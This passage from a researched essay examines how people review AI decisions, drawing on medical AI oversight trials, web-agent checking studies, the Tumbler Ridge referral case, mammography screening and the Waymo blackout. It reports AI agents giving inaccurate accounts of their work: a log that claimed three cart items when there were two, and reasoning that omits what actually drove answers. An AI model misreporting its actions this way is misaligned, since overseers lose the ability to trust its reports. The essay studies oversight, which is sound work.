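Independent physicians rated the overall quality after review favourably in 68% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 35% for the early-career physicians and 43% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took about 40% less physician time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. These comparisons somewhat overstate the AI's advantage because the clinicians had no training in interviewing patients by text without giving advice. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of clinicians' usual performance. Google's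 parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

The reviewers' edits had mixed effects. They consistently corrected invented details and often added advice to seek more urgent care. But they improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about 7% of cases and reduced it in 22%. They also tended to improve the follow-up plans but worsen the choice of tests. One of g-AMIE's notes had missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and rated gallbladder inflammation less likely as a result. A physician who read only that note would have found its reasoning consistent.

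The independent physicians considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in half of g-AMIE's cases. In another 43%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately. Some of these judgments may reflect ordinary disagreement between physicians, and the reviewers had no specific training for the task. Still, seeing the whole interview did not make their corrections reliable.

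In a later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE interview 100 real patients of a Boston clinic before their appointments and gave the patients' clinicians the transcript and a summary. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they reported that they had not had a chance to review either one, and even a complete record can't help a clinician who has no time to open it.

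### Is a transcript better than a summary?

A direct test would give some reviewers only a summary and others the transcript and documents, using the same cases with known errors. Vedadi and colleagues gave every reviewer both, so their trial cannot separate the effects of the two. The nearest published comparison seems to be *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), which reports three studies of how people check an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

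In the first, participants had the agent's full trace, a record of its steps with screenshots. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at it ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

The second study added one of three condensed displays to the trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between displays, which may account for some of the gap. Participants went back to the full trace most often when they had the list, which suggests it worked partly by prompting them to check the details.

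The third study compared the plain trace with a version that added this list and linked each item to the evidence. Accuracy was 73% with the plain trace and 77% with the additions, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a study. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the plain trace and 4.8 with the additions. An office that adds a similar checklist to its transcripts could therefore make its caseworkers more confident when they accept a wrong answer.

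None of these experiments removed the trace, so they do not show what reviewers lose without it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a wider shortage of evidence, since most research either tests artificial checking tasks or is conceptual. The case for transcripts therefore rests less on a measured gain than on the fact that the caseworker can't act on the trader's sentence if she never sees it.

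### Forty hours of reading

The office in the earlier example decides 10,000 claims a year. Suppose it has 40 hours to review them, and its caseworker reads 240 words a minute.

| Claims reviewed | Time for each | Words she could read |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 seconds | about 60 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 minutes | about 580 |
| 240 | 10 minutes | 2,400 |

A reviewer can read a recommendation and click in 14 seconds. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline answers.

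At 2.4 minutes per claim, the caseworker can read a summary and look at one or two documents. In ten minutes she can read a moderately long transcript and the bank statements, but in 40 hours she could do this for only 2.4% of the claims. Reading every file this way would take 1,667 hours, about a year's work for one full-time caseworker, which some offices might decide is worth paying for. If she has only 40 hours, she can read transcripts only if the office selects which claims she reviews.

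Using those hours to read fewer files more thoroughly can leave more errors uncorrected. In the earlier example, the system was wrong on 30% of ambiguous claims, and reviewers who read 1,000 of these files caught 150 of the 300 errors. If they read 240 of them thoroughly instead, they would find 72 errors if they missed none. Thorough reading corrects more errors only if quick review catches fewer than 24% of them, or if the office can pick out files in which errors are more common.

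Quick review may well fall below 24% when the answer depends on something a claimant wrote in the middle of a long message, but it should do much better when one payslip decides the claim. An office could therefore check most escalated claims briefly against the key document, and read in full only those that depend on the claimant's own account.

### Approving an answer and judging a case

Time is only one of the differences between rubber-stamp review and escalation with a full transcript.

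| | Rubber-stamp review | Escalation with a full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Seconds | About ten minutes in the example |
| Independence from the system's framing | Almost none | Partial, because the system chose the questions |
| Power to change the result | Often only formal | Real, if the decision waits for her and she can seek more facts |
| Record left for appeal | A name, a time and a click | The evidence, her decision and her reasons |

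The way a case is presented can influence a reviewer even when the reviewer has the final say. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still decided what to do with each suspect, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

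A reviewer who can read the transcript depends less on the system's account of the case, but still depends on which questions the system asked. On average, g-AMIE's interviews covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario. That was more than either group of clinicians covered, and a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all of them. But a physician who read the transcript learned nothing about the signs that g-AMIE had left out. The office could also hide the recommendation until the caseworker has read the file, although the heart-sound trial gives no reason to assume that this will improve her decisions.

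A reviewer's power to change the result depends on what she can do next. In interviews, g-AMIE's reviewers complained that they could only send the message or request a follow-up consultation. They wanted to call the patient, order tests or arrange emergency care. In the trader's case, a caseworker who can only approve or refuse might refuse a claim that she could have settled by calling to ask whether his brother can confirm the loan.

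The record matters most if the trader appeals. After a rubber-stamp review, he and the tribunal have only the refusal and proof that someone clicked on it. With the transcript, they can find his sentence about the loan and ask why she gave it no weight. But the transcript doesn't show how much of it she read, a problem the clinicians in Boston illustrate. The office could ask her to identify the passages she relied on, which would take a minute or two and give the tribunal something to test.

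### Objections to transcripts

Transcripts are long, and a decisive sentence is easy to miss. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained that the agent's trace was verbose and repetitive. More careful reading may not be enough if the reviewer doesn't know what she is looking for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect. They readily identified faulty work when a test visibly failed, but often missed silent defects and stayed confident. Some had run only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. This suggests that the office should send an open question with each escalated claim, such as "Where did the £1,500 come from?" The caseworker could then search the transcript for the answer.

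Reading at this depth is also tiring. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE found it mentally demanding to edit its long notes. A caseworker with ten minutes per claim would get through 48 transcripts in an eight-hour day, and she would probably read the last few badly. But 240 transcripts a year is about one per working day, so the office can avoid most of this problem by spreading them out.

Privacy is a more serious concern when transcripts leave the office. People tell an interviewer things that do not affect the decision, and the trader's messages also contain information about his brother. In the Boston study, a hospital employee removed all identifying health information from the transcripts by hand, and a second person checked them before they went to Google. Letting a caseworker who already has access to the trader's file read his transcript adds little privacy risk, but sending transcripts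 to an outside contractor, or keeping them for years to train the office's next system, adds much more.

Finally, a transcript may contain the system's written reasoning, which is not a reliable account of how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, but newer agents have also given false accounts of their actions. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

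Plausible reasoning can also persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong answer. In the second of these studies, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The caseworker should therefore treat the system's reasoning as a claim to check, and give more weight to the trader's words and the documents. If her job were to repair the system, she would need to know why it recommended refusal. But to decide whether to pay the trader, she needs to know whether he has to repay the £1,500. His message and bank statements are evidence of that, whatever the system's reasons were.

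## What can review add when people disagree about the right answer?

More information can settle an ambiguous case, as the trader's sentence about the loan did. The late claim from the woman who nursed her dying father is contested. A full transcript might show, for example, that she went to work during those weeks, but this may only narrow the disagreement over whether she had good cause.

So an office can't judge its review of contested cases by counting the errors it catches. Suppose 100 people apply late with arguable excuses. One experienced caseworker would accept 70 of them. Her colleague would accept only 40 of those 70 and refuse everyone else. If the system's answers match the colleague's, it makes no errors by his standard and 30 by hers.

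Real measurements have the same problem. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research on software that detects toxic comments. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the software's score falls from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers count the labels that the majority had outvoted. The score falls because more people's opinions count, not because the comments are harder to classify.

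Contested cases can still contain ordinary errors. The system might misread the date of the father's death, or refuse the claim for a reason that neither caseworker would defend, such as the claimant's surname. A reviewer can correct these errors, and her correction of the date counts because it is accurate, which anyone could check. She then has to decide on good cause, where informed people support different answers. That decision counts because the office gave her the authority to make it, even though a colleague might have decided the other way.

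### Why rules leave contested cases

An office cannot avoid all of these disputes by writing a more precise rule, for reasons the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's toy car with an electric motor. Hart used the term "open texture" to describe how the general words of a rule have clear applications and also a fringe of doubtful ones.

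He gave two connected reasons. People who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't settled what they want to happen in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever wrote the park rule wanted peace and quiet, but never considered how much of it to give up for children's enjoyment. When the case of the toy car comes up, someone has to weigh the two for the first time, and the decision makes the rule's aim more definite.

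The office could replace "good cause" with "the death of a parent in the previous 30 days". This would settle many late claims, but the next claimant might be late because he was nursing the aunt who raised him. A clerk who applied the new rule literally would refuse him, although nobody had decided that people like him should lose their benefit. Hart thought legal systems have to compromise between rules that officials can apply without fresh judgement and standards, such as "good cause", that leave some questions open until a case arises.

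In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin argued against Hart that legal principles still bind a judge when the rules don't settle a case, and that even a hard case usually has a right answer. If he is correct, one of the two caseworkers is mistaken about the late claim. But Dworkin did not think that any mechanical procedure could prove which answer is right, so a manager who accepts his theory still has no list of correct answers to check the caseworkers' decisions against.

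### What a person's decision can supply

A human decision on the late claim can have authority that the system's answer lacks. If the law lets officials judge what counts as "good cause", a claimant who loses can trace the result to someone with the legal power to decide it. If an office lets software decide such claims instead, whoever approved the software has chosen how to treat every late claim, possibly without knowing that there was a choice.

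The caseworker is also answerable for her decision, since a supervisor or tribunal can ask her to defend it. This is fair only if she had real power over the result. Otherwise she becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The office can also make someone answerable without having a person decide each claim separately. A senior official could publicly take responsibility for how the software handles late claims, which would at least give claimants and legislators a person to question.

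Hearings are harder to provide in large numbers. The claimant might explain that her father had been afraid to be left alone, or that she didn't open her post for a month. These details may not change any fact the office considers relevant, but they can change how much weight someone gives to the facts. A hearing has value only if the listener can still be persuaded and can change the result, so an interview with a caseworker who must follow the system's answer is not enough.

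Finally, the decision can come with a reason. If the claimant is told "You could have applied in the week after the funeral" instead of just "No good cause shown", she can challenge that reason and the tribunal can reject it. If the reason survives, the office can apply it to the next bereaved claimant. A language model can write a reason too, and a tribunal can assess it on its merits, but the office still needs someone to adopt that reason as its policy and apply it the next time.

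An office could check whether review of contested claims is working by asking whether the reviewer heard the claimant, gave a relevant reason and treated similar claims alike. Clicking "approve" doesn't ensure any of this. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) takes a similar approach to training. In one exercise, a panicking user asks a chatbot for privacy, and trainees discuss whether it should alert someone. The exercise has no single correct solution, so trainees have to identify the values in conflict and justify their choice.

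### The objection that a lone reviewer adds only chance

A sceptic could reply that a reason is little comfort to a claimant if another caseworker would have given an equally good reason for paying her. The best-known evidence for this view comes from American asylum cases. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed several large sets of decisions, including about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. They compared judges who sat in the same court and heard applicants from the same country. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

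The court did not choose judges based on the strength of the case, so differences between the applicants could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Across the country, female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors conclude that the most important moment in many cases is when a clerk assigns the file to a judge.

Chance would also decide some claims at the benefits office, though on a smaller scale. Of its 100 late claims, 30 would succeed with one caseworker and fail with the other. If the system had decided all of them, people in the same position would at least have received the same answer.

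This is a strong objection to sending contested claims to one person without guidance, but a weaker argument for leaving them to the system. A program that copied the stricter Miami judge would remove the disparity by refusing nearly everyone, and consistency is not worth much if the standard is indefensible. Language models also vary from one run to the next, as Yorke found, although less than those judges did.

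The asylum figures, too, cover more than contested cases. Many asylum claims depend on whether the judge believes the applicant, which is a question of fact, and some of the differences between judges must come from plain mistakes. The figures therefore show how much can depend on the choice of judge, but not how much of that variation comes from reasonable disagreement. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors proposed remedies including better training and more careful review on appeal, rather than removing the judges.

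### Panels, appeals and new rules

An obvious remedy is to ask more than one person. Suppose three randomly chosen caseworkers vote separately on a late claim and the majority decides. The table shows how often two identical claims would then receive different answers.

| Share of all caseworkers who would accept the claim | One caseworker decides | Three caseworkers vote |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 5% |
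| 75% | 38% | 26% |
| 60% | 48% | 46% |

A panel protects claimants from the occasional outlier when nearly all the staff agree, but when they are closely divided, it takes three times as many readings and the result still depends almost as much on chance as it would with one reader. Discussion before the vote might bring the caseworkers closer to agreement, but it might also let the most senior one decide for everybody.

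The best argument for a panel in a closely divided office is that it reveals the division. When one caseworker decides, the file records an acceptance or a refusal, and no one learns that half her colleagues would have disagreed. A panel that records a two-to-one vote and the dissenter's reason gives the claimant grounds for an appeal. After several such votes on bereaved claimants, the office also knows that its rule has a gap.

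An appeal gives the claimant a second hearing, usually before someone with more authority. It helps only the people who bring one, and if a different official decides each appeal without explaining it, the outcome again depends on which official the claimant gets. The American asylum system moved in that direction in 2002, when the government let single members of its appeal board decide most cases, often without giving reasons. *Refugee Roulette* found that applicants' success rate before the board then fell sharply.

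Appeals make later decisions more consistent when the appeal body publishes reasons that other decision-makers have to follow. Gordon and colleagues mention Facebook's Oversight Board as an attempt to set such precedents for decisions about online content. They also cite research in which juries of a platform's members made its contested decisions seem more legitimate. Legitimacy is a benefit, but people can regard a procedure as legitimate even when it treats them inconsistently.

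The office can also refer the question to whoever writes the rule. A ministry might decide that nursing a dying relative excuses a delay of up to two months. This treats everyone in that position alike and takes the decision away from individual caseworkers. But referral is slow, and Hart's argument implies that the new rule will have doubtful applications of its own. Referral therefore suits questions that keep coming up, but it is a poor way to decide an urgent claim while the claimant waits for money.

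These responses work better together. A single caseworker could decide most contested claims and give her reasons, while a panel decided those with severe consequences and a small random sample of the rest. When a panel split, the office would follow the majority and send the disagreement to whoever wrote the rule, so that the claimant got an answer within days and the rule was improved for later claimants.

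### Predicting who would disagree

All of this assumes the office can recognise a contested claim, which a confidence score may not reveal. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, addresses this by predicting individual people's answers.

Most classifiers learn from items that several people have labelled, and developers usually keep only the majority's label. Gordon and colleagues keep every person's labels and train a model to predict how each person would label a new item. The user then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women. The software picks matching people from the dataset, predicts each one's answer and combines the predictions. It repeats this with other people who fit the same description, then reports an overall verdict and the jurors' predicted votes. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

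Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging whether comments were toxic. The juries gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data set, and using these juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. This shows that the usual method already involved a choice about whose opinions counted, and that the choice affected the results. It doesn't show that the new classifications were better, because there is no neutral standard to compare them with.

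*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) presents a model that predicts how members of the group a text targets would rate it. The model was also better than the baseline at predicting how much people would disagree, which is what an escalation trigger has to measure. But *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding information about people's demographic groups did not significantly improve predictions of their individual labels. An office should therefore be wary of a model that is said to predict what women or older caseworkers think about a claim.

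To use such a model, the benefits office would need several caseworkers' independent decisions on the same claims. Most offices keep only one decision per claim, so the office would have to start by having two or three people each decide the same sample of claims. The model could then send a late claim to a panel when it predicted that caseworkers would disagree. The caseworker might also see the best argument for each answer instead of a single recommendation. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated AI in which people who saw arguments for competing options reviewed more of the contentious cases themselves.

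A predicted jury should not make the decision, though. The simulated jurors have not heard the claimant, and the people they are modeled on never agreed to decide her claim. If she loses by seven predicted votes to five, she has nobody to ask why.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its staff had considered telling the police but did not.

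O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities".

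The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The Next Web (2026) adds that some employees recommended calling, but the company's leaders decided against it.

OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company says it found no credible or imminent planning. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, it also says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause.

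The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes complaints in which 30 people who were present at the shooting allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled its investigators' advice to alert the police. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part. He says the investigators and the legal department report to him.

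On either account, the case reached people who could read the flagged conversations. The case was ambiguous because nobody could be sure what the user intended. It was also contested, because people can agree on the chance of an attack and still disagree about how high it must be to justify reporting someone to the police. The published accounts don't make clear which of these questions divided the staff.

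The threshold seems to have mattered a great deal. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. She says the company would refer the same account today under the new criteria. This is the company's own assessment, made when it already knew about the attack. O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter, and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked exactly when the change took effect. Still, if she is right, adding reviewers in June 2025 might have changed nothing as long as they applied the old threshold faithfully.

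After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, so it also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. It promised direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. In *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, OpenAI says that mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases.

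The attack does not show where the threshold should be. Deciding that would require knowing how many users had similar conversations and never hurt anyone, which OpenAI has not published. A referral also might not have prevented the attack, since local police had already visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms.

A lower threshold also hurts people who intend no harm. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Rijo describes one of the two cases OpenAI linked to, that of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The authorities held him for 54 days. He denies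 guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

The usual remedies for disagreement don't suit this kind of decision well. Users can appeal a ban, but the people in danger can't appeal a decision not to call the police, because they don't know about it. Recording a panel's dissent would be more useful. If OpenAI's reviewers regularly split over the meaning of "imminent", whoever sets the threshold could see this in the votes before anyone is hurt.

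British Columbia's premier, David Eby, objects to OpenAI setting the threshold at all. In February, he called for a national minimum standard and said AI companies cannot be trusted to write their own. Canada's privacy law did not require private companies to report such behaviour to the police. The province sued OpenAI in California in September. The case centres on a duty to warn that no court has yet applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A legislature would have a better claim than OpenAI to decide how much privacy to give up for safety, and its rule would cover every company. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the threat in each conversation was credible.

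## What happens where the hard cases are the ones sent to people?

In the Tumbler Ridge case, a hard decision reached people who could read the conversations, but one case can't show how well this arrangement works in general. Much better evidence comes from two large studies of breast cancer screening, which measured what happened when software directed radiologists' attention towards some scans and away from others.

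### One reader or two

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Nearly all the women are healthy, so most of this work confirms that nothing is wrong. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether software could pick out the scans that needed a second reader. It randomly assigned women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers, and analysed results for 105,915 of them (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

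The software scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score as they read but were told to switch on the software's marks of suspicious areas only at the end. They could also refer a difficult scan to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

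| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

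*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final result, shown in the last row of the table. The true difference could lie anywhere between 35% fewer interval cancers with AI and 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the new arrangement counted as no worse than the old one, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers. The new arrangement did find a larger share of all the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three reports measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

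The result has already influenced policy. An Italian guideline panel now suggests using AI to decide whether each scan gets one reader or two, according to Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the sorting, because the software also marked suspicious areas and the radiologists knew each scan's score. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make the radiologists look harder at high-risk scans and call back fewer healthy women from the low-risk group. But the radiologists still used their own judgment. They were told to call back women in the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back only 38.9% of them.

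### High risk and ambiguous

Every scan in MASAI still had a human reader. The programme originally had two readers for each scan, and the savings came from dropping most of the second readings. The benefits office, whose staff read 1,000 of its 10,000 claims, has no second readings to drop. To copy MASAI, every claim would need one caseworker to read it, and the riskiest would need two.

The software also sorted scans by risk, which is different from ambiguity. A large, obvious tumour is high-risk but easy to recognise, while a faint shadow in dense tissue might get a middling score and still divide two radiologists. Risk and ambiguity overlap a good deal in screening because cancer is rare. Even if all 338 cancers in the AI group had scored 10, more than 90% of the 3,800 scans with that score would have been free of cancer, so a score of 10 left far more doubt than a score of 1. The overlap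 could be much smaller in a benefits office. A claim with an obviously forged payslip is high-risk but easy, while the late claim from the woman who nursed her father might get a low risk score despite being hard to decide.

In MASAI, ambiguous scans went to a joint meeting, and radiologists rather than the software chose which scans to send. They referred 3.8% of scans in the AI group and 3.7% in the other group. When only one radiologist read a low-scoring scan, that radiologist could still ask for help with it. If an office's system settles easy-looking claims alone, nobody reads those claims who could ask for help.

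Some cancers get low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study from Norway, found that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers, which implies that MASAI's rule would have assigned most of them to one reader. But screening had already missed these cancers, so a second reader might not have found them either.

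### Germany's safety net

In PRAIM, a German study, software could prompt radiologists to reconsider decisions they had already made. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared results with and without the software for 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and in the AI group at least one of them used the software.

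The software labelled 59% of the AI group's scans "normal" and 1.5% highly suspicious. It made no prediction about the rest because its confidence was too low, so the radiologists judged the most uncertain scans without a suggestion. They also read the suspicious scans without help at first. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, the "safety net" marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

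The alert appeared for 2,233 women, and radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077 of them. Doctors then diagnosed 204 cancers, or one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and only follow-up over several years can show how often they were right.

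This form of escalation is unusual because strong disagreement between the person and the machine triggers it. It can catch errors the person makes confidently. A benefits office could do the same by having a caseworker decide each claim first and the system flag only strong disagreements. In the heart-sound trial, judging first did not improve physicians' accuracy, but in that trial the AI gave its answer on every case.

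With AI, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after statistical adjustment. They called back about as many women in each group. The adjustment matters because radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI. Some used it for scans labelled normal, then switched to their old software for the others. Some of the study's authors work for Vara, which makes the software. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of 26 studies, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) warn that non-randomised studies report larger and more precise gains, a pattern that differences between the groups would produce, so MASAI is the firmer evidence.

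In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for a scan labelled normal, 30 seconds for one without a label and 99 seconds for one that triggered the safety net. Radiologists spent more time on the doubtful scans but still read the others. Sixteen seconds is about what the caseworker would have for each claim if she reviewed all 10,000 in 40 hours, but an experienced radiologist can take in four images much faster than she can read a file. At least some of the quick readings were more than rubber stamps, since screening found 20 cancers among the scans labelled normal.

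There were 154,891 of those scans, so the 20 cancers were about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. This is some of the best evidence that people can leave easy cases to a machine with little harm. But the calculation is based on non-randomised data, and Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that the research supports AI as a second reader and a sorting tool, not as a replacement for radiologists.

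### When the hard cases arrive together

A screening programme sends the invitations, so it knows roughly how many scans to expect each week. Other hard cases come in bursts. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on many main roads.

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they cross. The worker advises the car but does not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). During a power outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, the company says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). It also says that the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation and that the resulting backlog delayed some replies, which added to the congestion.

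City records support this account and add consequences that Waymo left out. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) repeats figures that Waymo gave the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on after 96% of these stops. One stopped car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold.

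The agency says it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut using its records, and some cars may have stopped for reasons other than waiting for a reply. But at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests was the main reason for the stoppages, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The company said it then employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. One operator for about 43 cars may be plenty on a normal day, when few cars need advice at once.

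During the blackout, many cars needed advice for the same reason. They ran similar software and hesitated at the same unfamiliar conditions. Hard cases often share a cause. A benefits office could get many at once after a large employer closes, a payroll company changes its payslips or a ministry rewrites a rule.

An office that plans its staffing around the average number of escalated claims would not anticipate the backlog that a surge can cause. Suppose the office escalates 40 claims on an average day, and its caseworker can decide 48 at ten minutes each. If the claims had unrelated causes, a day with more than 60 would come less than once a year. Then an employer closes, and the system escalates 120 claims a day for one working week. By Friday evening, 360 claims are waiting. Once escalations fall back to 40 a day, she can clear only eight claims from the backlog daily, so catching up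 takes another 45 working days.

Cases can also make each other harder. Photographs from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for research on internet law, suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. Remote workers who answer each request separately may not see which cars those are.

### What the system does while it waits

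An escalation policy has to specify what the system does until a person answers. Stopping can do harm even when it looks cautious. A car stopped in front of an ambulance is dangerous, and if a benefits system pays nothing until a caseworker decides, a claimant who is waiting is in the same position as someone who has been refused.

The right default depends on which mistake is easier to undo. The office could continue an existing payment until a person decides whether to stop it, and could pay a new claimant a provisional amount. It would lose some money to people who turn out not to qualify. The caseworker could also start with the claims where a delay would do the most harm, and a second team could handle claims that had waited ten days.

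Screening has an easier version of this problem. German programmes typically complete the examinations of women without cancer within two weeks, so a scan can wait for its second reader. MASAI also had a fallback for the 342 scans its software could not process: two radiologists read them, as they would have before the trial.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of questions its cars send to remote workers. It gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was young. This can be reasonable under the cost rule for escalation, because a long queue delays every review. But it also removes a human check in conditions that the cars seldom meet. Whether that is safe depends on how often the remote workers' replies changed what a car did, and Waymo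 gives no figure for this in its account.

The company also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. Neither change proves that the cars would cope with something worse. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. A California law requires companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds from July 2026. That would help the dispatcher on hold, but it does not limit how long a car may wait for a response to its own request for help.

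Switching the system off is also a slow remedy. Waymo says it suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., but the cars already on the streets still had to leave, and the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m.

### Losing the practice

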